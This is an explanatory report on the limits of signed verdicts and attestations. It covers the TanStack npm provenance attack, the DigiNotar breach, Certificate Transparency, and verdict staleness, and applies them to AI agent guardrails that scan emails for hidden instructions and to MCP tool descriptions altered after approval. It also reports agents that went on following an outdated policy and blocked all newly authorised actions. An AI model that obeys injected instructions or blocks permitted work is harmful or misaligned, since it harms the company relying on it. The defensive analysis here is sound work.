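The signed score is still an average, with sampling uncertainty. In one test of the prototype, a small Llama 3.1 model produced toxic output for 12 of 500 prompts (2.4%). The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 1.4% to 4.1%, and signing the score doesn't narrow it. The score also doesn't show whether the response in front of the user is toxic. A guardrail does examine that response, though it may misjudge it.

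The optional first stage lets a provider have the smaller version audited and deploy the full one. The signed record proves that the smaller version came from the full one, but it can't prove that they behave alike, which anyone relying on the audit has to assume. In the prototype, the small version scored 51.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and a higher-precision version scored 58.9%, though a difference in how much text each could process may explain part of that gap. Their toxicity rates were much closer, at 2.4% and 2.6%. Whether a score carries over from one version to the other probably depends on what the test measures.

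Running the model inside the TEE avoids the problem with OpenRouter, but it was slow and expensive. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor without a TEE and $0.12 on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times relative to the graphics processor, but that matches the price without a TEE. At their prices, running the model with the TEE cost about 48 times as much as on the graphics processor. They estimate that graphics processors with built-in TEEs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

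Relying parties also have to trust the TEE's vendor, which in both prototypes is Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several vendors' TEEs, so that each party can choose which record to believe. But a flaw in any one of these TEEs could then expose the model or the test questions.

### Valid provenance on malicious packages

On May 11, 2026, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The packages belong to TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. Each package received two malicious versions a few minutes apart, according to a GitLab advisory. People download one of the affected packages more than 12.7 million times a week, according to Unit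 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

All 84 versions came with validly signed provenance. According to the SLSA project's account of the incident, the provenance identified the builder as a machine hosted by GitHub, the source as TanStack's own repository, and the build instructions as the project's official release workflow on its main branch. All of this was true. The project's genuine release process had started on GitHub's machines, and the malicious packages came out of it.

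The provenance was therefore indistinguishable from that of a legitimate TanStack release. By the observation limit, any policy based only on the provenance has to treat both releases alike. Many security guides recommend checking that a package comes from the expected builder, but this one did, so it would have passed. That check helps when someone builds an impostor package elsewhere and can't obtain provenance that points to the real project.

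Both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure", which set these releases apart because a failed run shouldn't publish anything. The provenance didn't include that status, and standard tools for checking provenance don't look it up. The SLSA project estimates that an alert on packages from failed runs would have caught the problem within minutes, but adds that this wouldn't be a complete defence.

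The provenance also left open whether anything else had influenced the build. Level 3 would require the platform to guarantee three things that matter here:

- One build can't plant false entries in a cache (stored files that speed up later builds) that another build uses.
- A build can't get at the platform's secrets, such as the signing key.
- A build can't affect the environment of a later build.

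The SLSA project concludes that the attack violated all three requirements. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which doesn't include them, so the platform had never guaranteed isolation for these builds.

Several reports nevertheless described the packages as having Level 3 provenance. Unit 42, for example, called this the first documented worm to publish malicious npm packages with "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance". These reports mistakenly treated the level as part of what the signature had validated, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that Level 3 isolation had failed. Unit 42 does correctly explain that provenance confirms which pipeline built a package, but not whether that pipeline had been compromised.

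The SLSA project has an interest in defending Level 3, but GitHub's documentation supports the project's account. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* puts attestations from GitHub's build service at Level 2 by default, and GitHub has no obvious reason to understate its level. Developers can reach Level 3 by running the build in a shared, vetted workflow. GitHub explains that signing then happens on infrastructure separate from the rest of the build. The SLSA project notes that relying parties then have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow instead of each developer.

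The project also argues that a Level 3 platform would have prevented this attack. That is nearly true by definition, because Level 3 requires this kind of interference to be impossible. A relying party's harder problem is knowing beforehand whether a platform meets that requirement. If a verifier had wrongly listed GitHub's standard build service at Level 3, it could have issued validly signed VSAs marking the malicious packages "PASSED" and "Level 3".

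A second incident three weeks later shows a problem that isolation between builds doesn't address. According to Unit 42, attackers published malicious versions of at least 32 Red Hat packages on June 1, again with accurate provenance. They had used an employee's compromised account to add code that nobody reviewed. Even a perfectly isolated platform can build unreviewed code as instructed. SLSA's separate Source track records evidence such as whether a change went through the required review, but a relying party benefits from that evidence only if its policy requires it.

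### How far a signature reaches

People who call a pass "verified" may have any of five properties in mind:

| Property | What it means | Does a valid signature establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The record comes from the named issuer | Yes, if only the issuer can use the key |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the record or the item since signing | Yes, if the relying party also compares the digest |
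| Correct execution | The named program ran as described, without interference | Only if the signer could observe the program and the program couldn't influence the signer |
| Accuracy of the check | The check separates bad items from good ones | No, this takes tests on items whose status is known |
| Safety of the object | Using the item will not cause harm | No, this also depends on the base rate, the coverage and the intended use |

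The condition on authenticity mattered in the TanStack case, where the signatures came from the project's genuine publishing identity but its maintainers hadn't decided to publish the signed packages. A signature shows that someone used a credential, and the relying party has to infer that the credential's owner intended that use.

TEEs and Level 3 platforms give more assurance that the check executed correctly. Both are designed to isolate the signer so that the program it describes can't interfere with it. The assurance depends on how good that isolation is, and the relying party usually has to trust a vendor or an assessor about that.

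A signature can still make a pass more reliable by excluding forged ones. In the first supplier-email example, the guardrail missed 10 of 100 bad emails, and about 1 in 9,900 passed emails was bad. Suppose that 20 of the 100 bad emails had arrived with a forged "passed" mark. The guardrail would miss 8 of the other 80, so 28 bad emails would reach the planning agent marked as passed, or about 1 in 3,500 marked emails. If the guardrail signed its marks and the planning agent checked the signatures, the figure would return to 1 in 9,900. To improve on that, the company would need a guardrail with a lower miss rate or fewer bad emails to begin with.

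## What certificate authorities show about trusted issuers

Signing the guardrail's marks prevents forgery only while nobody else can get a mark signed. Websites have depended on the same condition since the 1990s. When a browser opens an encrypted (HTTPS) connection to a site, the site presents a certificate that links its domain name, such as example.com, to a public key. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate. In RFC 9334's terms, the site is the attester, the CA is the verifier and the browser is the relying party. Certificates follow the passport model, since the CA checks once and the site then shows the result to every visitor.

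### What a certificate attests

Most website certificates rely on domain validation, a check that the applicant controls the domain. The applicant sends the certificate authority (CA) a public key and a domain name, such as example.com. The CA replies with a random value, which the applicant puts somewhere that only someone who controls the domain should be able to write, such as a file on the website or an entry in the domain's records in DNS, the internet's directory of names. The CA looks up the value and signs the certificate if it matches. Software can do all of this in seconds. Since March 2025, industry rules have also required CAs to repeat the lookup from several places on the internet, because a lookup from one place can return a false answer.

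The certificate then supports the claim that whoever submitted this key controlled example.com at the time of the check, but no claim about who they are or what they intend. A criminal who registers a misspelled version of a bank's name does control that domain, so a CA that issues a certificate for it has made no mistake. For an extended validation (EV) certificate, the CA also confirms the legal identity of the organisation behind the site, but that organisation may still cheat its customers.

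### Root lists

A browser's maker ships it with a root store, a list of the CAs it trusts, which few users ever look at. According to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, certificates from any other CA can trigger warnings and error pages in Chrome unless the user's own settings recognise that CA.

In general, any CA on the list can issue a certificate for any domain. The browser has no record of which CA a site's owner chose, so it accepts a certificate from a company the owner has never dealt with. *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, reports that hundreds of companies worldwide issue certificates.

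Suppose a root store lists 100 CAs, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of letting someone obtain a false certificate, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. A site's owner can't lower that figure by choosing a careful CA, because the false certificate can come from any of the other 99.

Domain owners can publish a list of the CAs they permit, and industry rules have required CAs to check it since 2017. This prevents some honest mistakes. But because the CA itself checks the list, it doesn't protect against an intruder who controls the CA.

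### DigiNotar

That happened in 2011 to DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that began as a collaboration of notaries. It issued certificates for websites, for legally binding electronic signatures and for Dutch government services. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, the final report of the security company Fox-IT, reconstructed what happened:

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 17 | An intruder enters the outer part of DigiNotar's network |
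| July 1 | The intruder reaches the part that contains the certificate servers |
| July 10 | The intruder obtains the first false certificates, including one for Google's sites |
| July 19 | A routine test reveals false certificates, and DigiNotar starts revoking them |
| July 20 | The last known false certificates date from this day |
| August 4 | Large-scale interception of connections to Google begins, almost entirely in Iran |
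| August 28 | A Gmail user in Iran posts a warning that his browser displayed |
| August 29 | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| September 3 | The Dutch government withdraws its trust in DigiNotar |
| September 20 | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

DigiNotar required two people to approve each ordinary application before its software automatically signed the certificate. The false certificates skipped the approval but had the same signature. The routine test on July 19 detected them because it compared the certificates with DigiNotar's administrative records. Staff had only just restored the test after it had been out of order.

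Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but call the list incomplete. They found the certificates by their conspicuous names, such as Google, Skype and the CIA, and could have missed a false certificate with an ordinary name. They recovered 333 of the certificates and knew the other 198 only from log entries. They also found 236 serial numbers that matched no certificate they had. Some of these probably belong to the missing 198, but even if all 198 are among them, 38 remain unexplained. Those may come from further false certificates or from software errors.

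The intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's CAs. The logs were generally stored on those servers, and the investigators found evidence that they had been tampered with. A suspicious log entry could still be informative, but the investigators could conclude nothing from the absence of one. In the odds formula, the likelihood ratio of a clean log is close to 1, because an intruder who can delete entries makes a clean log almost as likely when false certificates have been issued as when they haven't.

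Only evidence from outside DigiNotar's servers helped to rule out abuse of any of its keys. A CA could sign only when staff had used a smartcard to activate its private key in a separate hardware module. DigiNotar had no records of when its smartcards were in use, except that the card for a CA that served retail card payments had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder could have abused every key DigiNotar managed except that CA's.

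Certificates dated before the intrusion couldn't be trusted either, because the software may have been able to copy a genuine certificate's serial number and dates and change only the key. A browser could not use the date to detect that such a certificate was new. By the observation limit, nobody could separate DigiNotar's good certificates from its bad ones by inspecting them, so industry standards required revoking them all.

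### A status service that answered "good"

Browsers could check whether a certificate was still valid using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The browser sends the certificate's serial number to the CA, whose server returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Between July 30 and August 29, DigiNotar's server returned "good" 654,313 times for the false Google certificate. The requests came from 298,140 IP addresses, a count that only roughly indicates how many people were affected.

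The server was working as designed. Prins (2011) explains in Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, that the server answered "revoked" only for certificates that DigiNotar had revoked. The normal answer for a serial number with no record was "good". Under RFC 2560, the standard at the time, "good" meant at least that the certificate was not revoked, but the CA might never have issued it. Browsers needed confirmation that DigiNotar had issued the certificate and still stood behind it, but the server only checked whether the serial number was on a list of revoked certificates.

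Lengthening that list couldn't solve the problem. DigiNotar's logs recorded the names on certificates but not the serial numbers, and revoking a certificate requires its number. On Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the default on September 1:

| DigiNotar's records for the serial number | Answer before the change | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Issued and still in force | Good | Good |
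| Revoked | Revoked | Revoked |
| No record | Good, or in some cases unknown | Revoked |

The new default covered false certificates that nobody had found yet, but it would also reject any genuine certificate missing from the records. The server would still answer "good" for a false certificate with the same serial number as a genuine one, because an OCSP request contains only a serial number. Neither default helped software that never sent OCSP requests, such as Internet Explorer 6.

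Since 2013, the successor standard, RFC 6960, has allowed CAs to answer "revoked" for certificates they never issued. DigiNotar's old default worked like a planning agent that drafts a payment unless it sees "failed".

### What the auditors had passed

Browser makers accepted CAs partly because they had passed audits, and DigiNotar had passed its own. *Independent Auditors' Report* (de Bruijn, 2008) contains PricewaterhouseCoopers' opinion, which covers DigiNotar's EV service from May 2007 to November 2008. DigiNotar's management had asserted that its controls gave reasonable assurance that, among other things, its keys and certificates were secure. The auditors concluded that this assertion was fair in all material respects, except for a field missing from the certificates.

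The auditors also limited what readers could infer from their report. They warned that errors or fraud could go undetected, and that changes to the system or weaker compliance could invalidate the conclusions for later periods. They made no representation about "the suitability of any services of DigiNotar for any customer's intended purpose". A browser maker that used the report to decide whether to trust DigiNotar in 2011 would have been making each of the inferences that the auditors had declined to support.

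DigiNotar also had a more recent pass. In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, Schultze (2011) asked on a Mozilla mailing list whether DigiNotar had a current EV audit when the intruder broke in. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, replied that it held a certificate of conformity with European standards issued on November 1, 2010, about eight months before the first false certificate.

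People on the list then discussed what had gone wrong. Jean-Marc Desperrier suggested that the audit criteria might have allowed serious weaknesses, that DigiNotar might have hidden something, or that the auditors might have done poor work. Nobody could tell which, because the public had only a short statement. An employee of another CA wrote that its own audits against the European standards produced reports of 50 to 80 pages. A former auditor who signed as Ian G thought part of the problem was how people read audits, since audits assess degrees of risk while Mozilla treated the result as a yes or no.

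The Dutch government had also relied heavily on the audit reports, according to a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*, 2012). The reports listed only departures from the standard, so if one didn't mention a requirement, readers couldn't tell whether DigiNotar had met it or the auditors hadn't tested it. The minister wanted future audits to make clear which standard the auditors had tested and with what result, and to examine the computer systems as well as how managers oversaw them.

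This last change might have mattered. In 2011, Prins found outdated software on DigiNotar's public web servers and no antivirus protection on the servers he investigated. An auditor who examined the machines in 2010 would probably have noticed these problems if they already existed. But the published evidence doesn't establish that they did, so it doesn't show that the 2010 audit reached a wrong conclusion about the period it covered.

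### How users read the padlock

For years, browsers showed a padlock next to the address of any site with a valid HTTPS connection. *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022) reports a survey of 1,880 Chrome users in the United States about what they took the padlock to mean. The researchers, who worked at Google, showed each participant a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with the padlock, a neutral settings symbol in its place, or no icon. At the end, participants ticked every statement they thought the padlock conveyed.

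Only 11% of respondents gave the correct answer, ticking connection security and nothing else. 59% expected connection security along with other protections, and 30% expected only other protections. About half thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site.

The 11% figure may be too low. It counts as mistaken the 74% of participants who also ticked "the website is secure", and some of them may have meant that the connection was secure. But the padlock was also associated with more trust in the shop. Among participants who saw it, 89% of those who mentioned it when explaining their judgment said they would probably go ahead with their order, compared with 63% of the others. Among those who mentioned it, 88% of the people who misunderstood it called the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

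The share of participants who said they would probably continue fell from 74% to 50% when the same shop was shown without the icon. They were responding to a picture in a survey that asked about security, and people who are actually shopping may pay less attention to the icon.

The following year, Google announced in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023) that Chrome would replace the padlock with a settings symbol, and it made the change that September. Google argued there that the misunderstanding was harmful because nearly all phishing sites (fake sites that collect passwords) use HTTPS. Honest sites normally use it too. If the two groups display a padlock at nearly the same rate, its likelihood ratio for honesty is close to 1, and a shopper learns almost nothing about the shop from it. The padlock is still good evidence about the connection, which is all the certificate was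 meant to protect.

Chrome now labels pages without HTTPS "Not secure" instead of highlighting the pages that have it. A planning agent could likewise stop when content fails a scan for hidden instructions, without treating a pass as a reason to make a payment.

### Certificate Transparency

On the Mozilla mailing list in September 2011, the security specialist Florian Weimer proposed requiring every trusted CA to publish all the certificates it issued. Owners of important domains could then search the list for certificates they had never ordered. Eddy Nigg, who ran the CA StartCom, expected CAs to refuse for reasons of competition and privacy, and remarked that there shouldn't be any false certificates to start with. Later that year, the Google engineers Ben Laurie and Adam Langley proposed a system of public logs, which became Certificate Transparency. It works as follows:

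1. The CA prepares a draft of the certificate, marked so that browsers will reject it, and sends the draft to several public logs.
2. Each log's server confirms that the draft comes from a CA it recognises. It returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the entry within a set time, traditionally 24 hours.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it.
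4. The operator adds the entry to the log, which can only grow.
5. When a site presents the certificate, the browser looks for timestamps from enough logs that it recognises. Chrome has required them for all new certificates from publicly trusted CAs since 2018, and asks for two or three depending on the certificate's lifetime.
6. Domain owners, or services they hire, search the logs for their names and compare the results with the certificates they ordered.

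To make secret changes detectable, the log's server computes a hash of every entry, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until a single hash remains. The operator signs that final hash. Altering or removing an old entry would change it. To prove that an entry is in a log of a billion, the operator supplies only about 30 hashes, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries. An operator might still show different logs to different people, but those people could discover this by comparing the signed hashes.

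None of the first five steps establishes that the domain's owner asked for the certificate. A timestamp is evidence that a log received the certificate by a certain time, and a false certificate can have as many timestamps as a genuine one. Errors are found only at the sixth step, and only if somebody looks for them.

DigiNotar's intruder obtained the Google certificate on July 10, and the mass interception began on August 4. If browsers had required timestamps in 2011, they would have rejected the certificate unless it had them, and a certificate with timestamps would have appeared in public logs by about July 11, more than three weeks before the interception. Google would still have needed to notice the entry and get the certificate revoked. A small business that never searches the logs might not notice a false certificate for its own site, and someone who used a false certificate within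 hours of obtaining it could do harm before the entry was public.

The logs fix what was wrong with DigiNotar's own records. A domain owner who searches the logs and finds nothing unexpected has real evidence, because a browser that enforces the rule rejects unlogged certificates. This evidence depends on log operators keeping their promises, so browsers require timestamps from more than one log.

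### Removing an authority

A browser maker that loses confidence in a CA can take it off the list. Most browser makers removed DigiNotar within days of the discovery. Revoking the certificates took longer. Those for Dutch government services remained in force until September 28, and the tax administration, having taken extra precautions, kept some of its certificates after November 1. In its letter, the ministry concluded that invalidating certificates endangers the electronic services that depend on them, and advised users to keep a spare from another supplier. In *DigiNotar*, Van der Meulen (2013) lists the lack of an effective plan for limiting the damage among the weaknesses that turned the breach into a disaster.

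Later removals have usually been less abrupt. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large American CA, from that November. Google cited years of compliance failures and improvements that Entrust had promised but not made. The failures were largely errors in the contents of certificates and slowness in revoking them, rather than a break-in like the one at DigiNotar. Mozilla made a similar decision, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor.

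In May 2025, Google announced the same measure against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates* (2025) reports that it applies only to certificates issued after July 31, 2025. Under the policy in Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), a CA must bring Chrome's users more value than risk, and a CA that has had incidents must show continuous improvement. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a commentary on the decision, argues that some CAs repeatedly fail to accept that principle.

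Google could keep trusting the older certificates because it had no reason to think they were false, whereas nobody could vouch for any of DigiNotar's. A CA could evade a cut-off date by writing an earlier date into a new certificate, so Chrome uses the earliest Certificate Transparency timestamp, which comes from the log instead of the CA.

CAs are sometimes removed from root stores for reasons other than misconduct. Mozilla's *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* (2026) describes changes that retire older root certificates, carry out CAs' own requests and separate the certificates used for websites from those used for email. A company that finds a CA missing from a root store would have to find out why before drawing conclusions about certificates it has already accepted.

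### Where guardrails differ

A company that uses several guardrails recreates the problem with root lists if its planning agent accepts a "passed" mark from any of them, because a bad email then needs to get past only the weakest. In 2011, Chrome addressed this problem for Google's own domains by applying an extra check to their certificates, which is why the Gmail user in Iran saw a warning. The planning agent could similarly require a mark from one particular guardrail before it drafts a payment.

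Certificate Transparency is harder to copy for runtime checks. Whether an applicant controls a domain at a given moment has a definite answer, and the domain's owner knows which certificates it has ordered. But whether an email is "safe" often has no definite answer, and usually no one already knows it. If a guardrail vendor published every email it had passed, someone would have to judge each one again to find the bad ones, while Google could easily recognise a certificate it hadn't ordered. Publishing the emails would also expose customers' correspondence, whereas a public website already shows its certificate to anyone who connects.

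A single error is also weaker evidence of a problem at a guardrail vendor than at a CA. One false certificate for Google shows that something went wrong at the CA, and a browser maker can demand an explanation. A guardrail with a miss rate of 10% lets some bad emails through even when it works as described, so one miss doesn't show that anything has gone wrong at the vendor. Browser makers also decide which CAs everyone else will accept, but no group has that power over guardrails, so each company has to decide for itself which ones to accept.

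The CAs' experience is more useful for questions about a payment that have definite answers. A supplier knows its own account number, so whenever that number changes in the company's records, the company could notify the supplier at an address already on file. A supplier that hadn't changed banks could then object, even if the guardrail had passed the email. The company would have to wait for the reply before paying, or it would learn about the error only after the money had gone.

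## When the checked thing changes or the verdict expires

A company that confirms a supplier's account number on Monday and pays on Thursday relies on a three-day-old answer. Programmers call these moments the time of check and the time of use. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) apply the idea to AI agents in *Mind the Gap*. An agent reads or validates something in one step and acts on it later, and the action goes wrong if the thing has changed in between. A pass can therefore be correct when the guardrail issues it and out of date when the payment agent relies on it, even if both work as designed.

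### What can change after a pass

Suppose the company extends its check on supplier emails. A pass now also means that nobody has paid the invoice yet, and that the amount is below €10,000, the limit for payments without a person's approval. An invoice for €7,000 passes at 9:00, and the payment agent pays it at 15:00. The email, its surroundings or the rule could change in those six hours:

| What changes | Example | Does a hash of the email reveal it? |
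|---|---|---|
| The object | Someone replaces the invoice attached to the stored email | Yes |
| The surroundings | Another agent pays the same invoice | No |
| The rule | The company lowers the limit to €5,000 | No |

If the pass includes a hash of the email and its attachments, the payment agent can recompute the hash at 15:00 and detect any change to them. The hash doesn't cover web pages the email links to. It also stays the same when another agent pays the invoice or the company lowers the limit, because neither event changes the email or its attachments.

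When several agents work at once, the conditions a check relied on can change within a fraction of a second. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of its daily limit of 10. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit. Each request passes because 9 + 1 doesn't exceed 10, but if both transfers go ahead, the team will have spent 11. The transfers come from different accounts, so looking for conflicts within each account wouldn't reveal the problem.

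An outdated rule can also block work that the current rule allows. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested groups of agents after a policy change, including 120 cases in which the new policy authorised an action. Agents that used a stored copy of the old policy carried out none of these actions, and agents that reread the policy carried out all of them.

A pass can include a hash of the object and version numbers for its surroundings and the rule. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a protected record that ties an authorisation to one action, its exact details and the versions of the policy and other facts behind it. The system compares the record with the current versions when the action takes effect. This only works for facts that have version numbers, and the company has none for its supplier's dealings with banks.

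### Three ways to establish freshness

For facts without version numbers, a relying party can at least limit the age of the evidence. In RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

With synchronised clocks, the verifier signs a timestamp together with its result, and the relying party subtracts the timestamp from the current time to get the result's age. If the planning agent accepts results up to ten minutes old, it can use a pass from 14:05 until 14:15. Both sides need clocks they can trust, and the age limit has to allow for differences between them. If the guardrail's clock is four minutes fast, a 14-minute-old pass looks ten minutes old. Many trusted execution environments have no clock of their own, so they would have to get the time from the machine they are designed not to trust.

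A nonce is an unpredictable number that the relying party, here the planning agent, sends with its request. The guardrail signs the nonce together with the result, which proves that it signed after the planning agent sent the request. The clocks don't have to agree, but the method takes an extra exchange of messages, and the planning agent has to remember each nonce until the answer arrives. The method also doesn't suit a mark that the guardrail attaches when the email arrives, before anyone has asked for it. A nonce only dates the signature, not the scan. At 14:05 the guardrail could sign a scan result stored since the morning, so the planning agent has to trust it not to.

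Epoch identifiers are labels that a central service sends to all components at intervals, for example every ten minutes. The guardrail includes the latest label in its result, and the planning agent checks that the label is current. Only the central service needs a clock, and no component has to store individual requests. But labels reach different components at different times, so a planning agent that accepts only the newest label would reject some fresh results. If it also accepts the previous label, a result can be almost 20 minutes old. The method fails if labels arrive late or stop arriving, because old results then still look current. Signing the labels prevents forgery and numbering them can reveal a gap, but neither prevents delay.

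None of these methods closes the gap completely, because the facts can change immediately after the verifier collects its evidence. They let the relying party set a maximum age for the results it accepts.

### Adding up the longest exposure

These age limits add up when each component sets its own. Suppose the guardrail compares a supplier's bank details with a copy of a register, and the copy can be up to 5 minutes old. The guardrail's result is valid for 1 hour. The planning agent then stores "supplier confirmed" for 24 hours so it doesn't have to repeat the check for every invoice. In the worst case, the guardrail uses a copy from 9:00 and issues its result at 9:05. The planning agent accepts the result just before it expires at 10:05 and uses the stored answer until 10:05 the next day.

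longest exposure = age of evidence + validity of result + caching time
= 5 minutes + 1 hour + 24 hours = 25 hours 5 minutes

The cache accounts for nearly all of this exposure, and an up-to-date copy of the register would shorten it by only 5 minutes. Birkholz and colleagues warn relying parties not to use a result after it stops being fresh. If the planning agent stored the expiry time with the answer and checked it before every payment, the longest exposure would fall to 1 hour 5 minutes. If a drafted payment then waits two days for a manager's signature, the exposure grows by 48 hours unless the payment agent repeats the check.

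How much this matters depends on how often the facts change. If a supplier changes banks about once every 1,000 days, the chance of a change is about 0.1% within 25 hours 5 minutes and about 0.005% within 1 hour 5 minutes. These figures assume that the timing of the change is unrelated to the timing of the payment.

Website certificates have allowed much longer gaps between a check and reliance on it. Under rules that applied until March 2026, a certificate authority could issue a certificate based on a domain check up to 398 days old, and the certificate could then be valid for another 398 days. Browsers could therefore rely on a check that was up to 796 days old.

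### Revocation and short validity

An issuer can limit the damage from an outdated verdict by revoking it, or by making every verdict expire sooner. Industry rules require CAs to revoke certificates within 24 hours in some circumstances. But somebody has to notice the problem, the CA has to publish the revocation, and the browser has to look it up. DigiNotar's status service returned "good" for a false certificate because DigiNotar hadn't yet revoked it. An expiry date takes effect without these steps, as long as the browser checks the date.

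Suppose revocation works within a day for 90% of the certificates that become wrong and never works for the rest. If a certificate is equally likely to become wrong at any point in its life, it has half its life left on average when it does. Certificates that last 398 days would then stay in use for about 21 days on average after becoming wrong. With no revocation at all, 47-day certificates would stay in use for about 23.5 days. With both revocation and 47-day certificates, the average would fall to about 3 days.

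The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association of certificate authorities (CAs) and browser makers, has chosen to shorten certificate lifetimes while keeping revocation. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) says a certificate represents reality at one point in time and becomes less reliable as time passes. It argues that status services are too slow and inconsistent to protect users on their own, partly because not every problematic certificate gets revoked. Of the 30 CAs that voted, 25 supported the ballot and five abstained, while Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted in favour. The ballot took effect on May 16, 2025 (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Results of Review Period*).

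*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the dates of each step:

| Certificates issued from | Longest validity | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | About 1 |
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days | About 2 |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | About 4 |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | About 8 |

As of December 2026, the 200-day limit is in force. DigiCert, a large CA, has issued certificates valid for at most 199 days since February 24, 2026, and plans to lower that maximum to 99 days on March 1, 2027. Certificates issued just before the 200-day limit took effect can remain valid until April 2027, so browsers still encounter some with the old lifetime.

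Shorter certificate lifetimes also make websites more dependent on automatic renewal, since a site whose renewal fails has less time to recover before browsers reject its certificate. The ballot's supporters see the incentive to automate as a side benefit.

Renewing a certificate more often doesn't make the evidence more recent if the CA reuses its old domain check. The ballot therefore also reduces the maximum age of a reused check from 398 days to 10 by March 2029. The longest exposure will then be 10 + 47 = 57 days instead of 796.

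### Annual reviews at TRUSTe

TRUSTe, the company whose privacy seals appeared disproportionately on untrustworthy websites, promised to review its members every year. According to *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges* (2014), a summary of the case by the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe claimed that this review included checking for material changes to a company's privacy policy.

In November 2014, the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe, which it accused of skipping more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe's list had 1,554 sites in January 2006. If its membership stayed near that number, the alleged skips would be about 8% of the roughly 12,000 reviews it owed over those eight years. This estimate is rough because the number of members changed and one company could have several sites.

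An annual review should limit the exposure to about a year, but each skipped review adds another year if the seal stays up. Displaying the date of the last review would have revealed the skipped reviews, if TRUSTe updated the date only after a real review.

The FTC's final order prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or giving other companies the means to do so, such as inaccurate model language. It also requires TRUSTe to keep records of its work under a children's privacy programme for ten years. In its complaint, the FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. TRUSTe had become a for-profit business in 2008 but, according to the Los Angeles Times, let websites continue to describe it as non-profit.

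### Tool descriptions that change after approval

AI agents often find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a server to describe its tools and let an agent call them. A user or a scanner may approve a tool based on its description, but the server's owner can later change the description or the tool.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined the version histories of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, the owners had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and removed or replaced another 22.1%. A user's approval of "this server" would therefore often have applied to tools that no longer existed in the form the user approved.

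*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) measured changes by date, using 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry over 89 days. About 3.3% of servers changed their description within 30 days. That is much lower than the figures from the version histories, but Bharti looked only at each server's summary of up to 100 characters, which can stay the same while the tools change.

Bharti's data also shows why it is hard to choose one expiry period for every server. On a typical day, about 1.5% of servers changed some part of their registry entry. If these changes were spread randomly across servers, about 36% of servers would have changed at least once in 30 days, but only 11.9% did, because the same servers changed repeatedly. About three-quarters of servers never changed during the study. An expiry period short enough for the servers that change most often would force needless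 rechecks of most others.

Of the 18,543 current verdicts from Bharti's own scanner, which used a language model to judge each description, 747 (4.0%) applied to text that the registry no longer published. Only 13 of those 747 had passed their expiry date, so checking only expiry dates would have missed 98% of them. In 379 cases, the verdict was already out of date when the scanner issued it, because the scanner had worked from an old copy of the registry. In the other 368, the description changed later.

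Bharti's scanner now compares the hash of the judged text with that of the current text whenever someone reads a verdict, and labels the verdict stale if they differ. It also does not judge a copy of the registry more than 24 hours old, and it rechecks the whole catalogue periodically. Rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would catch about a fifth of later description changes among servers already in the registry, and this method can't rank new servers.

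*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes a similar defence for the agent's side. The tool's provider signs each version of the definition, and the user's software stores a hash of the version the user approved. If the hash or version number changes, the software asks for approval again. The definition can also include a hash of the tool's interface specification, so that a change to the interface requires a new version. But the provider can change the tool's code without changing its interface, and a hash of the definition would not reveal that. Users could also come to approve frequent requests routinely, given how rarely the testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command.

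### Plans based on old data

An agent can act on data that changed while it was planning, even if its tools stay the same. Researchers have only recently begun to measure this problem, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only two papers on it.

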